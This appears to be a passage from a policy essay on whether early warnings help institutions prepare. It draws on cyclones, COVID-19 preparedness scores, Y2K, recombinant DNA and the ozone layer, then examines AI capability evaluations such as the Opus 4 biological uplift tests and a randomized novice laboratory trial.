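If governments cannot respond fast enough, they could try to gain time by slowing AI development. In September, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he proposed legislation to this end in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

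One proposal, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would require a developer that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps to build its successor. METR's 85 days at Anthropic would have fitted within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

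The wait would probably gain less time than its full length, because researchers could keep using the older model. Suppose the new model would double the pace of research. In a 3-month wait, researchers using the old model would do work that would have taken a month and a half with the new one, so its successor would arrive only a month and a half later. An agency 4 months short of the lead it needed would have to receive its warning three model generations ahead for such delays to close the gap. The wait would also not slow the spread of a capability that already existed.

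Amodei also proposes that regulators could gain more time by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for these thresholds, so it is hard to say how often they would apply.

Critics disagree about whether Amodei's plan does too little or too much. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, argues that slowing development is not enough and wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check, and that regulating companies with many lawyers would let those companies shape the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei would apply the law only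 to frontier developers, which spares small firms at first, but the leading companies could still influence the rules a newcomer will face once it catches up.

Enforcement is another difficulty. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports required risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He also thinks that the leading companies have given outside evaluators less access than they promised. A waiting period would be hard to enforce too, because inspectors would have to judge whether a model was "much more capable" than the last and whether a project was really safety work. Some projects may be both, since a better method of training a model to follow instructions may make it safer and more useful.

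Competition also limits what a delay can achieve. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a very substantial delay when rivals are only months apart. A company that waits alone falls behind without giving governments much extra time, because a competitor may soon reach the same capability. An American law would solve this problem among American companies but would not bind Chinese ones, so Amodei proposes combining it with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. If those controls failed, a longer wait in the United States could give the world almost no extra time to prepare.

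## What earlier hazards and technologies show about warning

Extra months before a danger arrives help little unless warnings and preparations change the outcome. Researchers can measure this most easily for natural hazards, because similar storms strike the same coasts repeatedly and officials count the deaths. Storms harm people but don't make laws obsolete, so this evidence is about whether warning helps institutions protect people. There is much less evidence on whether warning also helps institutions keep up with new technology.

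### Three cyclones in Bangladesh

On 12 November 1970, a cyclone of moderate strength struck East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) at high tide, with a storm surge about six metres high. In *The deadliest tropical cyclone in history*, Frank and Husain (1971) estimated that it killed about 300,000 people, based on 200,000 confirmed burials and another 50,000 to 100,000 missing. In *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, Haque, Hashizume and colleagues (2012) put the toll at 500,000 and describe a hundredfold fall in deaths by 2007. If the 1970 toll was 300,000, the fall was still 70- to 90-fold.

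| Cyclone | Wind speed (km/h) | Deaths | Survey respondents who heard a warning | Households that evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 223 | 300,000 to 500,000 | no comparable survey | no comparable survey |
| 1991 | 225 | about 139,000 | about 60% | 30.5% |
| 2007 | 250 | 3,406 to 4,234 | 78% | 33% |

The 2007 survey figures come from *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul, 2008), which reports interviews with 257 heads of household in 13 badly hit villages about three months after the storm. The 1991 figures come from an earlier survey of a different stretch of coast.

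Before 1970 the coast had few cyclone shelters. After two cyclones killed about 20,000 people in 1960 and 1961, the government built 132 two-storey council offices whose upper floors could serve as shelters, according to *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*. The 1970 disaster led to a much larger effort. The government and the Red Crescent set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which now has 76,000 volunteers in 3,801 village units, according to *Building Resilience from the Grassroots*. The volunteers warn their own villages with megaphones and sirens, then help frail people, pregnant women and children reach shelters. The country also built thousands of shelters, extended its coastal embankments and replanted mangrove forest.

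Deaths fell by about 97% between the 1991 and 2007 cyclones, but the share of households that evacuated rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Even the government's own estimate for 2007, that 40% of coastal residents left home, would be a modest improvement. Better warning and evacuation, the usual explanation for the falling death toll, therefore do not fit these figures very well. *Why relatively fewer people died* (Paul 2009) points to other causes, including the duration of the storm and its surge, when and where it made landfall, the coastal vegetation and the embankments. The 2007 cyclone came ashore at the edge of the Sundarbans, a huge mangrove forest that absorbed some of its force.

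Wind speed is a poor guide to how deadly a cyclone will be. Haque and colleagues' list of storms includes one in 1997 that had the same wind speed as the 1991 cyclone and killed 410 people. Six years of extra preparation are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

### Shelters, volunteers and the last few hours

Comparisons within a single storm are more informative than comparisons between storms, because everyone faces roughly the same weather. *Cyclone Deaths in Bangladesh, May 1985* (Siddique and Euosof, 1986) covers two islands that the same cyclone hit severely. The families studied lost 40% of their members on Urir Char, which had no cyclone shelters, and 3.4% on Sandwip, which had at least eight. The islands may have differed in other ways, such as the height of the land, but the gap is so wide that shelters probably account for a good part of it.

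*Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern et al., 1993) found a similar pattern among 1,123 people in 45 groups of houses. Nearly 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. The sample was not random, and the people who reached strong buildings may have been younger, richer or already closer to them. Still, few people would doubt that a solid building above the water keeps people from drowning.

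People will not use a shelter if they do not know they need it. Paul reports that the village of Char Khali had a shelter in its centre in 2007, but neither the volunteers nor anyone else announced a warning. Most residents were too poor to own a radio. Nobody went to the shelter, and 74 of the village's 1,043 people died. Taken with Urir Char, this suggests that warnings and shelters are each much more useful when the other is present.

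Many people heard the official warnings about the 2007 cyclone long after they were issued. The government began issuing warnings five days before the cyclone and ordered evacuation about 27 hours before landfall. But nearly 60% of respondents who heard a warning heard it only two hours before the storm arrived, and about 41% received the evacuation order with less than an hour left. Of those who heard a warning, 73% heard it from volunteers, 16% from radio and 8% from television, but some of the volunteers' megaphones had no working batteries and others could not be heard over the wind.

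What people could do in the time they had then depended on how far they lived from a shelter. Among respondents who lived within a mile of a public shelter, 52% evacuated, compared with 8% of those who lived further away. Nearly 17% of those who did not evacuate had run to a shelter but turned back because it was full.

False alarms also weakened trust in warnings. Two months before the cyclone, the Bangladeshi authorities kept a tsunami warning in force after Indonesia had withdrawn its own, and moved more than a million people, but no tsunami came. Nearly 19% of those who stayed at home in November gave that false alarm as a reason for not believing the cyclone warning. In one district, some people went to shelters when told to, a day and a half early, but went home when the sky stayed clear. Of the nine factors Paul tested, trust in the warning was the most strongly associated with leaving,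 but only 37% of respondents trusted it.

Haque and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness programmes on deaths. They also say these measures appear to have saved millions of lives, but this is hard to reconcile with their own count of about 718,000 cyclone deaths in fifty years, most of them in 1970. A more cautious reading is that the whole system saved a great many people, but the share due to forecasts alone is unknown.

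A forecast may do little without the rest of a warning system. Foreign forecasters warned Myanmar of Cyclone Nargis several days before it struck in May 2008, but local authorities had not planned for it, few people received the warning, and evacuation came late. More than 140,000 people died or were presumed dead. Three years later, Queensland, Australia, evacuated hospitals and coastal towns hours before an even stronger cyclone, which killed nobody directly. But Australia is also far richer and has sturdier houses, so comparing the two cyclones doesn't show how much of the difference in deaths was due to planning.

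### What a day's notice is worth

Advocates of early warning often say that 24 hours' notice reduces property damage by 30%. The Global Commission on Adaptation, an international body of politicians, officials and business leaders, made this figure famous in its 2019 report *Adapt Now*, which applied it to both storms and heatwaves. The website Latinoamérica21 extends it to floods and tsunamis, but a tsunami usually arrives within a day of the earthquake that causes it, so 24 hours' notice is rarely possible. A single percentage is unlikely to be right for hazards that threaten such different things, in countries with such different buildings.

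Other estimates vary widely. IRDR's *Early warning system could reduce cyclone losses by 80 percent* reports that one day's notice of a cyclone could cut damage in Samoa by up to 20%, and that two days' notice could cut it by 80%. It is unclear why a second day would quadruple the benefit. Down To Earth's *For every $1 invested in EWS, there is a return of $6.0* describes a cost-benefit study of a Samoan warning system expected to cost $3.1 million over ten years and prevent $8.43 million of damage. That is a return of about $2.70 per dollar, less than half the $6 in the headline. These figures are also projections of what warnings would save, not comparisons of places with and without warnings.

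Forecast errors provide better evidence of whether warnings reduce damage. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) examined every hurricane that made landfall in the United States between 2005 and 2022. Forecasts led people to spend money on protection, and total damage was significantly higher when forecasters underestimated a storm's strength. These errors have little to do with how wealthy or well built a county is, so this design avoids most of the problems of comparing Australia with Myanmar.

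NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* reports that when forecasters expected a Category 1 hurricane, the weakest kind, and a Category 3 struck, damage in a county rose by roughly $500 million. Errors in forecast wind speed fell by nearly half between 2007 and 2020. According to Marketplace's *Better hurricane forecasts are preventing damage and saving money, study says* (2024), forecasters thirty years ago could predict the point of landfall three days ahead to within about 250 miles, and they have since cut the average error by more than half. This precision matters because people are unlikely to board up houses along hundreds of miles of coast.

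The hurricane study supports the weak claim, that warning helps if other things are equal, about as strongly as evidence from hazards can. It gives little support to the strong claim, because American counties already have roads, insurance, building codes and emergency services that let them act on a forecast.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested preparedness on a much larger scale. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The index uses 140 questions in six categories, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. Within months, researchers could compare countries' scores with their COVID-19 deaths.

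In the first studies, higher preparedness scores did not predict better COVID-19 outcomes. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between a country's score and its COVID-19 deaths per million up to July 2020, so countries rated as better prepared had, if anything, done slightly worse. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, concluded that the index did not predict how the richer countries of the OECD would respond.

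Part of the explanation is that countries with good laboratories and death registers count more of their dead. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows this effect using deaths in the 300 days after each country's first case, holding income constant. A preparedness score 10% higher was associated with a reported death rate about 3% higher, but with a death rate about 7% lower once the researchers corrected for missing deaths. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. When they also adjusted for age, the death rate was about 10% lower, a result of borderline statistical significance.

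COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and well-prepared countries tend to have older populations. Suppose that the disease kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.02% of everyone else in two countries that handle it equally well. If 20% of the first country's people are over 65 and 5% of the second's are, the first will lose about 0.22% of its population and the second about 0.07%. Crude death rates would make the first country's response look about three times worse.

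Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They began with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's excess deaths *E* by the number it would have had if each of its age groups had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

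*R* = *E* / Σ *u*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ is the American death rate in age group *i* and *p*ᵢ is the number of people the country has in that group. A ratio above 1 means that a country did worse than the United States once age is taken into account.

The correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before the age adjustment, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 after it. With income held constant, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

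Timing also explains some of the reversal. The virus reached well-connected rich countries early, when doctors knew least about it. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute most of the apparent paradox to epidemics that started earlier, older populations and misclassified deaths. In large EU countries and Britain, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between score and death rate was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

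However, the favourable association disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They note that these alternatives rely more on reported deaths. That may well make them worse, but in countries without good death registers every estimate comes from a model, and nobody can be sure which model is right. According to the GHS Index's own account of the study, some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to run the index.

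It is also doubtful that the index mainly measures preparedness. Its "risk environment" category, which covers factors such as political stability, inequality and infrastructure, had the strongest correlation with lower mortality (−0.59) and was the only category still associated with it after the change of death estimates. Government effectiveness, which is part of that category, had a correlation of −0.60, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning and −0.12 for rehearsing plans. The United States had the highest overall score but ranked 41st out of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted deaths.

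*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of plans from that of general capacity. It uses 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoids most of the modelling. Countries with higher scores on the index again had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when Jang and colleagues looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the association weakened and in most years was no longer significant. They conclude that the index mostly reflects a country's wider capacity.

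Splitting 59 countries in two leaves small groups, so the comparison could easily miss a real but moderate effect. When all six components were tested together for 2021, only early detection and the risk environment were still associated with excess deaths. Countries that scored better on early detection had fewer excess deaths, even with economic development in the model. The pandemic therefore offers some support for monitoring and rather more for general capacity. It offers little support for the idea that a written plan makes much difference by itself, which agrees with Britain's experience of its influenza plan.

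### The Year 2000 fault

For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have read January 1, 2000, as January 1, 1900. Few technological dangers have come with such good warning. Everyone knew the date, and engineers understood the fault and could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward.

Some programmers warned about the year 2000 computer bug in the 1970s, but most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. Governments then set up coordinating offices, and in 1998 the United States passed a law limiting the liability of companies that shared information about faults and fixes. Estimates of worldwide spending ran to several hundred billion dollars.

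The Y2K bug caused very little disruption. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites failed for a time, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Electricity, banking and air travel continued as usual.

People still disagree about whether repairs or luck explain why the Y2K bug caused so few problems. Sceptics, among them the Australian economist John Quiggin, point out that countries and small firms that did much less also had few problems. Defenders such as Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the repairs, reply that engineers found and corrected many real faults. Some of the countries that spent little depended less on computers. Others ran software that its American or European suppliers had already repaired.

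The faults that engineers found during testing are the best evidence here, because they do not depend on guessing what would have happened without repairs. They make it very likely that repairs prevented serious failures in banks and other large, interconnected systems. The sceptics could also be right, because their evidence is about the last part of the spending, which went on equipment that owners could have fixed cheaply after it failed. Much of that spending was probably unnecessary.

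The Year 2000 fault was also politically easy to deal with. Unlike an asbestos manufacturer, a bank that ignored the problem would have suffered most of the losses itself, and no one could postpone the deadline.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks.

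Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

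The responsible agency was able to respond quickly to this new technology, but conditions were unusually good. The people giving the warning would themselves have to stop work, so it was hard to dismiss them as outsiders who did not understand the work. Only a few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the NIH already had authority over most of them through its grants, so it needed no new law. Companies had so far invested very little money in the field.

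The case is much weaker evidence that warning prevented harm. No epidemic of engineered bacteria followed, but later experiments suggested that the original fears had been exaggerated, so the precautions may have prevented nothing. They did give scientists time to test those fears, and they were easy to loosen afterwards, in line with Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to change. The NIH relaxed its rules from the end of the 1970s.

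### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a prediction that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone there absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States and a few other countries banned CFCs in most spray cans by the end of the decade, but other uses kept growing.

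International action took longer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut production. Two months later, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

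The treaty came in 1987, thirteen years after the warning. By then DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits, and substitutes looked more feasible than they had ten years earlier. It is therefore hard to credit the ozone hole alone with ending the delay, even though it was a visible crisis. Scientists had also not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. The case partly supports the political view, because interests had to shift before governments would agree. It also partly supports the defenders of warning, because governments would have had nothing to agree on without the chemical research of 1974.

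Despite the long delay, governments could still limit the harm from CFCs because it built up slowly. The delay made the harm worse, since CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and everything released in the meantime went on destroying ozone. If the damage had arrived within two years of the first warning, the same governments would have acted too late to prevent any of it.

### Judging a disaster that did not happen

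When a warning helps prevent the harm it predicted, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the warning was needed. Suppose the chance of New Year 2000 passing quietly was 90% if computer date faults were serious and engineers had fixed them, and 95% if the faults had never mattered much. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely on 31 December 1999 should have lowered the probability of the first only slightly, from 50% to about 49%, after a quiet night.

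Organisations that work on prevention naturally prefer to credit prevention for low death tolls. IIED's *Cyclone Roanu hits Bangladesh* presents a storm that killed about 30 people as a success for risk reduction. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, states in *World’s deadliest tropical cyclone was 50 years ago* that far more people would have died since 1970 without its tropical cyclone programme. Both claims are plausible, but one would also expect a low death toll from a weak storm or a lucky landfall.

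Researchers can sometimes compare what happens with and without a warning, as they did with the two islands in 1985 and the hurricanes that forecasters got wrong. For the ozone layer, scientists understand the physics well enough to calculate what would have happened. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and several colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing. In that simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. No comparable model exists for how a legislature or regulator would have coped with a technology it was not warned about.

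GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) argues that governments may miss the dangers of AI or fail to act on them, as they have with earlier dangers. Its examples include the Morris worm, a program that disabled about a tenth of the early internet within a day in 1988; the COVID-19 pandemic; the gene-edited babies of 2018; and the failure of a 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. The examples are all failures, so they cannot show how often governments fail.

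These examples, chosen to illustrate bad governance, also do not share one cause, and more of them were failures to act than failures to notice the danger. Only the worm caught everyone by surprise. According to the commentary, there were early signs of the pandemic, and in the other two cases people recognised the danger but did not stop it.

Success stories are just as selective. Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths* describes an investigation that picked out Bangladesh, Cuba, Mozambique and several other countries for having fewer deaths than countries with similar risks and economies. That makes wealth a less likely explanation, but some countries would be in such a group by chance. According to PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), floods in Mozambique in 2013 killed and affected about 90% fewer people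 than those of 2000, but the 2013 floods were less severe and extreme poverty had fallen steadily. Those differences explain at least part of the drop.

A handful of storms cause most cyclone deaths, so chance has an especially large influence on the death toll. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* finds that two storms, Bangladesh's in 1991 and Myanmar's in 2008, account for more than two-thirds of the world's cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009. Any trend measured from one of these years will look like an improvement.

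The three technological cases show that institutions can respond to a technological warning, but not how often they do, because the cases are not a representative sample. Historians remember recombinant DNA and the ozone treaty because they turned out well, and the Year 2000 fault because so many people had expected it to turn out badly.

### How far a technology resembles a storm

Building a shelter does not change the next storm, so a concrete upper floor that kept people alive in 1991 will do so again if the surge is no higher. A volunteer who learned the evacuation route for one cyclone can also use it for the next. Forecasters get constant practice and find out within days whether they were right, which is a large part of why their errors have shrunk so much.

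People who develop or misuse a technology can react to a defence. If banks learn to spot one kind of fraudulent message, criminals will write another kind. A manufacturer facing a rule about one chemical may switch to a closely related one that the rule does not mention. Technology forecasters also have little chance to learn from repetition, since the most important inventions happen only once.

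The Year 2000 fault was much more like a storm than most technological dangers are, because its mechanism was fixed, its date was certain and nobody was trying to make it worse. CFCs were fairly similar. Companies changed their products, but the chemistry that destroyed ozone stayed the same, so a warning from 1974 was still accurate in 1987.

Recombinant DNA is a better comparison for a technology that people keep changing. Biologists kept inventing new methods after the Asilomar conference, and nobody could have written permanent rules in 1976. An NIH advisory committee reviewed new kinds of experiments and revised the guidelines as evidence came in, so the original warning did not have to be right about everything. This arrangement needed a research community small enough for its members to know about each other's work, and an agency that could withhold funding.

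The parts of the AI problem most like a storm are those that stay the same as models change. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack whether a person or a model wrote the malicious program. How criminals will use next year's models is much less like a storm, so the hurricane results are a poor guide to how useful a forecast of that would be.

Some of the difficulties in Bangladesh would probably be worse for a new technology. Coastal villagers knew what a cyclone was, and most had a simple way to protect themselves once they believed one was coming. Even so, two-thirds of the households Paul surveyed stayed at home. An official who receives a warning about an unfamiliar AI capability has to work out what it means before deciding whether to trust it, and may have no obvious way to protect people.

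## Whether tests before release give a reliable warning

The most specific warnings about AI come from capability evaluations, which developers usually run before releasing a model. If these tests are reliable, a government could learn what a model would help people do while only one company has it, but unreliable tests may give the government a false alarm or, worse, false reassurance.

### From a feared harm to a decision

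Testers begin by describing a harm, including who might cause it and what stops them now. For biological weapons, Anthropic was mainly concerned with people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It wanted to know whether a model could significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it.

Testers cannot let people build weapons to see whether a model helps them, so they use substitute tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory methods or writing a plan. They then try to get the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a published account of the model's tests, Anthropic says it used versions without safety training where it could, so that the models would not refuse dangerous requests. It also gave them search tools and specialist software, and rewrote their instructions after studying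 their failures.

Testers compare the model's score with a threshold, preferably one they set in advance. Somebody then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or order more tests.

Testers who misjudge the likely attacker at the start could run every task perfectly and still learn little about the danger. For example, they might plan for a complete novice when the most likely attacker is a trained biologist stuck on one step.

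Anthropic uses both easy and hard tests to check whether a model has a dangerous ability. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability, and one that reliably passes a hard test probably has it. If a model passes the easy tests but fails some of the hard ones, the company is unsure whether it has the ability.

### Questions, agent tasks and trials with people

Question sets are the cheapest tests because a computer can mark them. Their main advantage is that researchers can put the same questions to every model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about problems in laboratory work, often with pictures. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on its questions in their own specialities. In mid-2025, question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's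 biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

In an agent task, the model uses tools to complete a longer piece of work. Anthropic's virology tasks required models to design genetic sequences and write laboratory protocols, and a model succeeded only if it got every part right.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. This comes closest to what a government needs to know, because a model might answer expert questions well but be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, or it might only repeat what a search engine would find. Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so few developers run them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, although Epoch AI mentions that Meta ran one for Llama 3.

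Developers also ask experts to probe a model for weaknesses (red-teaming). Unlike a fixed question set, an expert can follow up a surprising answer. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, warns that finding no problem does not mean the risk is low. Results also depend on who does the probing, how many attempts they make and what tools the model has.

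### If-then commitments

A test score is useful only if somebody acts on it. Under the if-then commitments described earlier, a developer promises to take a specific measure if a model reaches a specific capability. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests that trigger these promises to tripwires. Promising in advance shortens response time because the developer has made much of the decision before the warning arrives.

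Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and many of the actions in them are triggered when a model reaches a set threshold. The promises differ a good deal. If a model reached OpenAI's "critical" level, the company would halt further development until its safeguards met a matching standard. Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" level. xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores. Outsiders can check these easily, but they may stop being informative once most models score well.

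Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company released Claude Opus 4. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's models before Opus 4 had all used level 2. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had to move up to a level with stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it.

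### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under level 2 but expected later models to come close to the threshold for weapons. It therefore began preparing level 3 safeguards before it knew whether the next model would need them.

The most direct test of Opus 4 was an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. With the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, scores were 1.70 times as high as with the internet alone.

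Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's measured uplift was within the acceptable range, but the groups were too small to be sure of the true figure. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points for both groups' average scores. If this margin is the spread of scores within groups of about nine people, a rough calculation puts the true uplift between 1.8 and 3.6. If it is the uncertainty in the averages, the range is wider.

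The upper line is also puzzling because, as Epoch AI points out, five times 25% is 125%, which no plan could score if the maximum was 100%. Anthropic gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not publish the marking scheme, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what would have counted as dangerous.

Other tests were more worrying. On the virology agent tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the danger out and scores above 80% as ruling it in. With five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Deloitte's experts questioned the model for three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. They also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the uplift trial, every participant made at least one critical mistake.

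Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with level 3 safeguards while it continued testing. Separate AI models checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company also used more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Sonnet 4 stayed at level 2.

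Epoch AI examined eight developers' biological tests and judged Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 largely justified, though it did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Steven Adler, who had led this kind of testing at OpenAI, treated the decision as a warning about other companies' models in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025). He expected several developers to match Opus 4 within months, some with weaker safeguards or none.

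The case also shows how easily a company can change a voluntary promise. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining level 4 by the time it reached level 3. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the May 2025 policy still did not publicly define level 4, and a spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated. Adler adds that Anthropic seemed to have weakened its security requirements just in time to meet them.

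### How much a flag should change anyone's mind

Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 80 dangerous ones and 180 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
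| Not dangerous | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged models are dangerous, or about 31%. Of the 740 unflagged models, 20 are dangerous, or about 3%. In general, if *b* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the test flags and *f* the share of harmless models that it flags, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is

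*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The test is useful even though most of its alarms are false, because a 31% chance that a flagged model is dangerous can easily justify a precaution. Under the rule used earlier for asbestos, prevention is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of harm times its size. For a flagged model, a safeguard that removed the danger would be worth up to 31% of the harm that a dangerous model would do, compared with less than 3% for a model that was not flagged.

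A test that flags nothing becomes less reassuring as models improve. If half of all new models were dangerous and the test worked as before, 80% of flagged models and 20% of unflagged ones would be dangerous. A developer that still relied on the test would take about seven times the earlier risk with each unflagged model it released.

Nobody knows the real values of *s*, *f* or *b* for biological tests. Unlike hurricane forecasters, testers rarely find out whether they were right. If a model passes its tests and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless, nobody may have tried to misuse it, or the safeguards may have worked.

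False alarms also do harm. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5, because they too often switched people with ordinary questions about health or biology to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced such switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Collingridge would have approved of a precaution that was so easy to correct, although some people got worse answers until Anthropic corrected it.

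### A trial in a working laboratory

Opus 4 was one of the models in a much larger experiment that began soon after its release. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

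Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On growing cells, one of the easier tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

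Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, which suggests that the models helped people get started and make progress even when they did not finish.

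These results are less alarming than those of the written tests. Participants struggled to get accurate answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading good instructions. Novices are also less able than experts to notice when a model is wrong.

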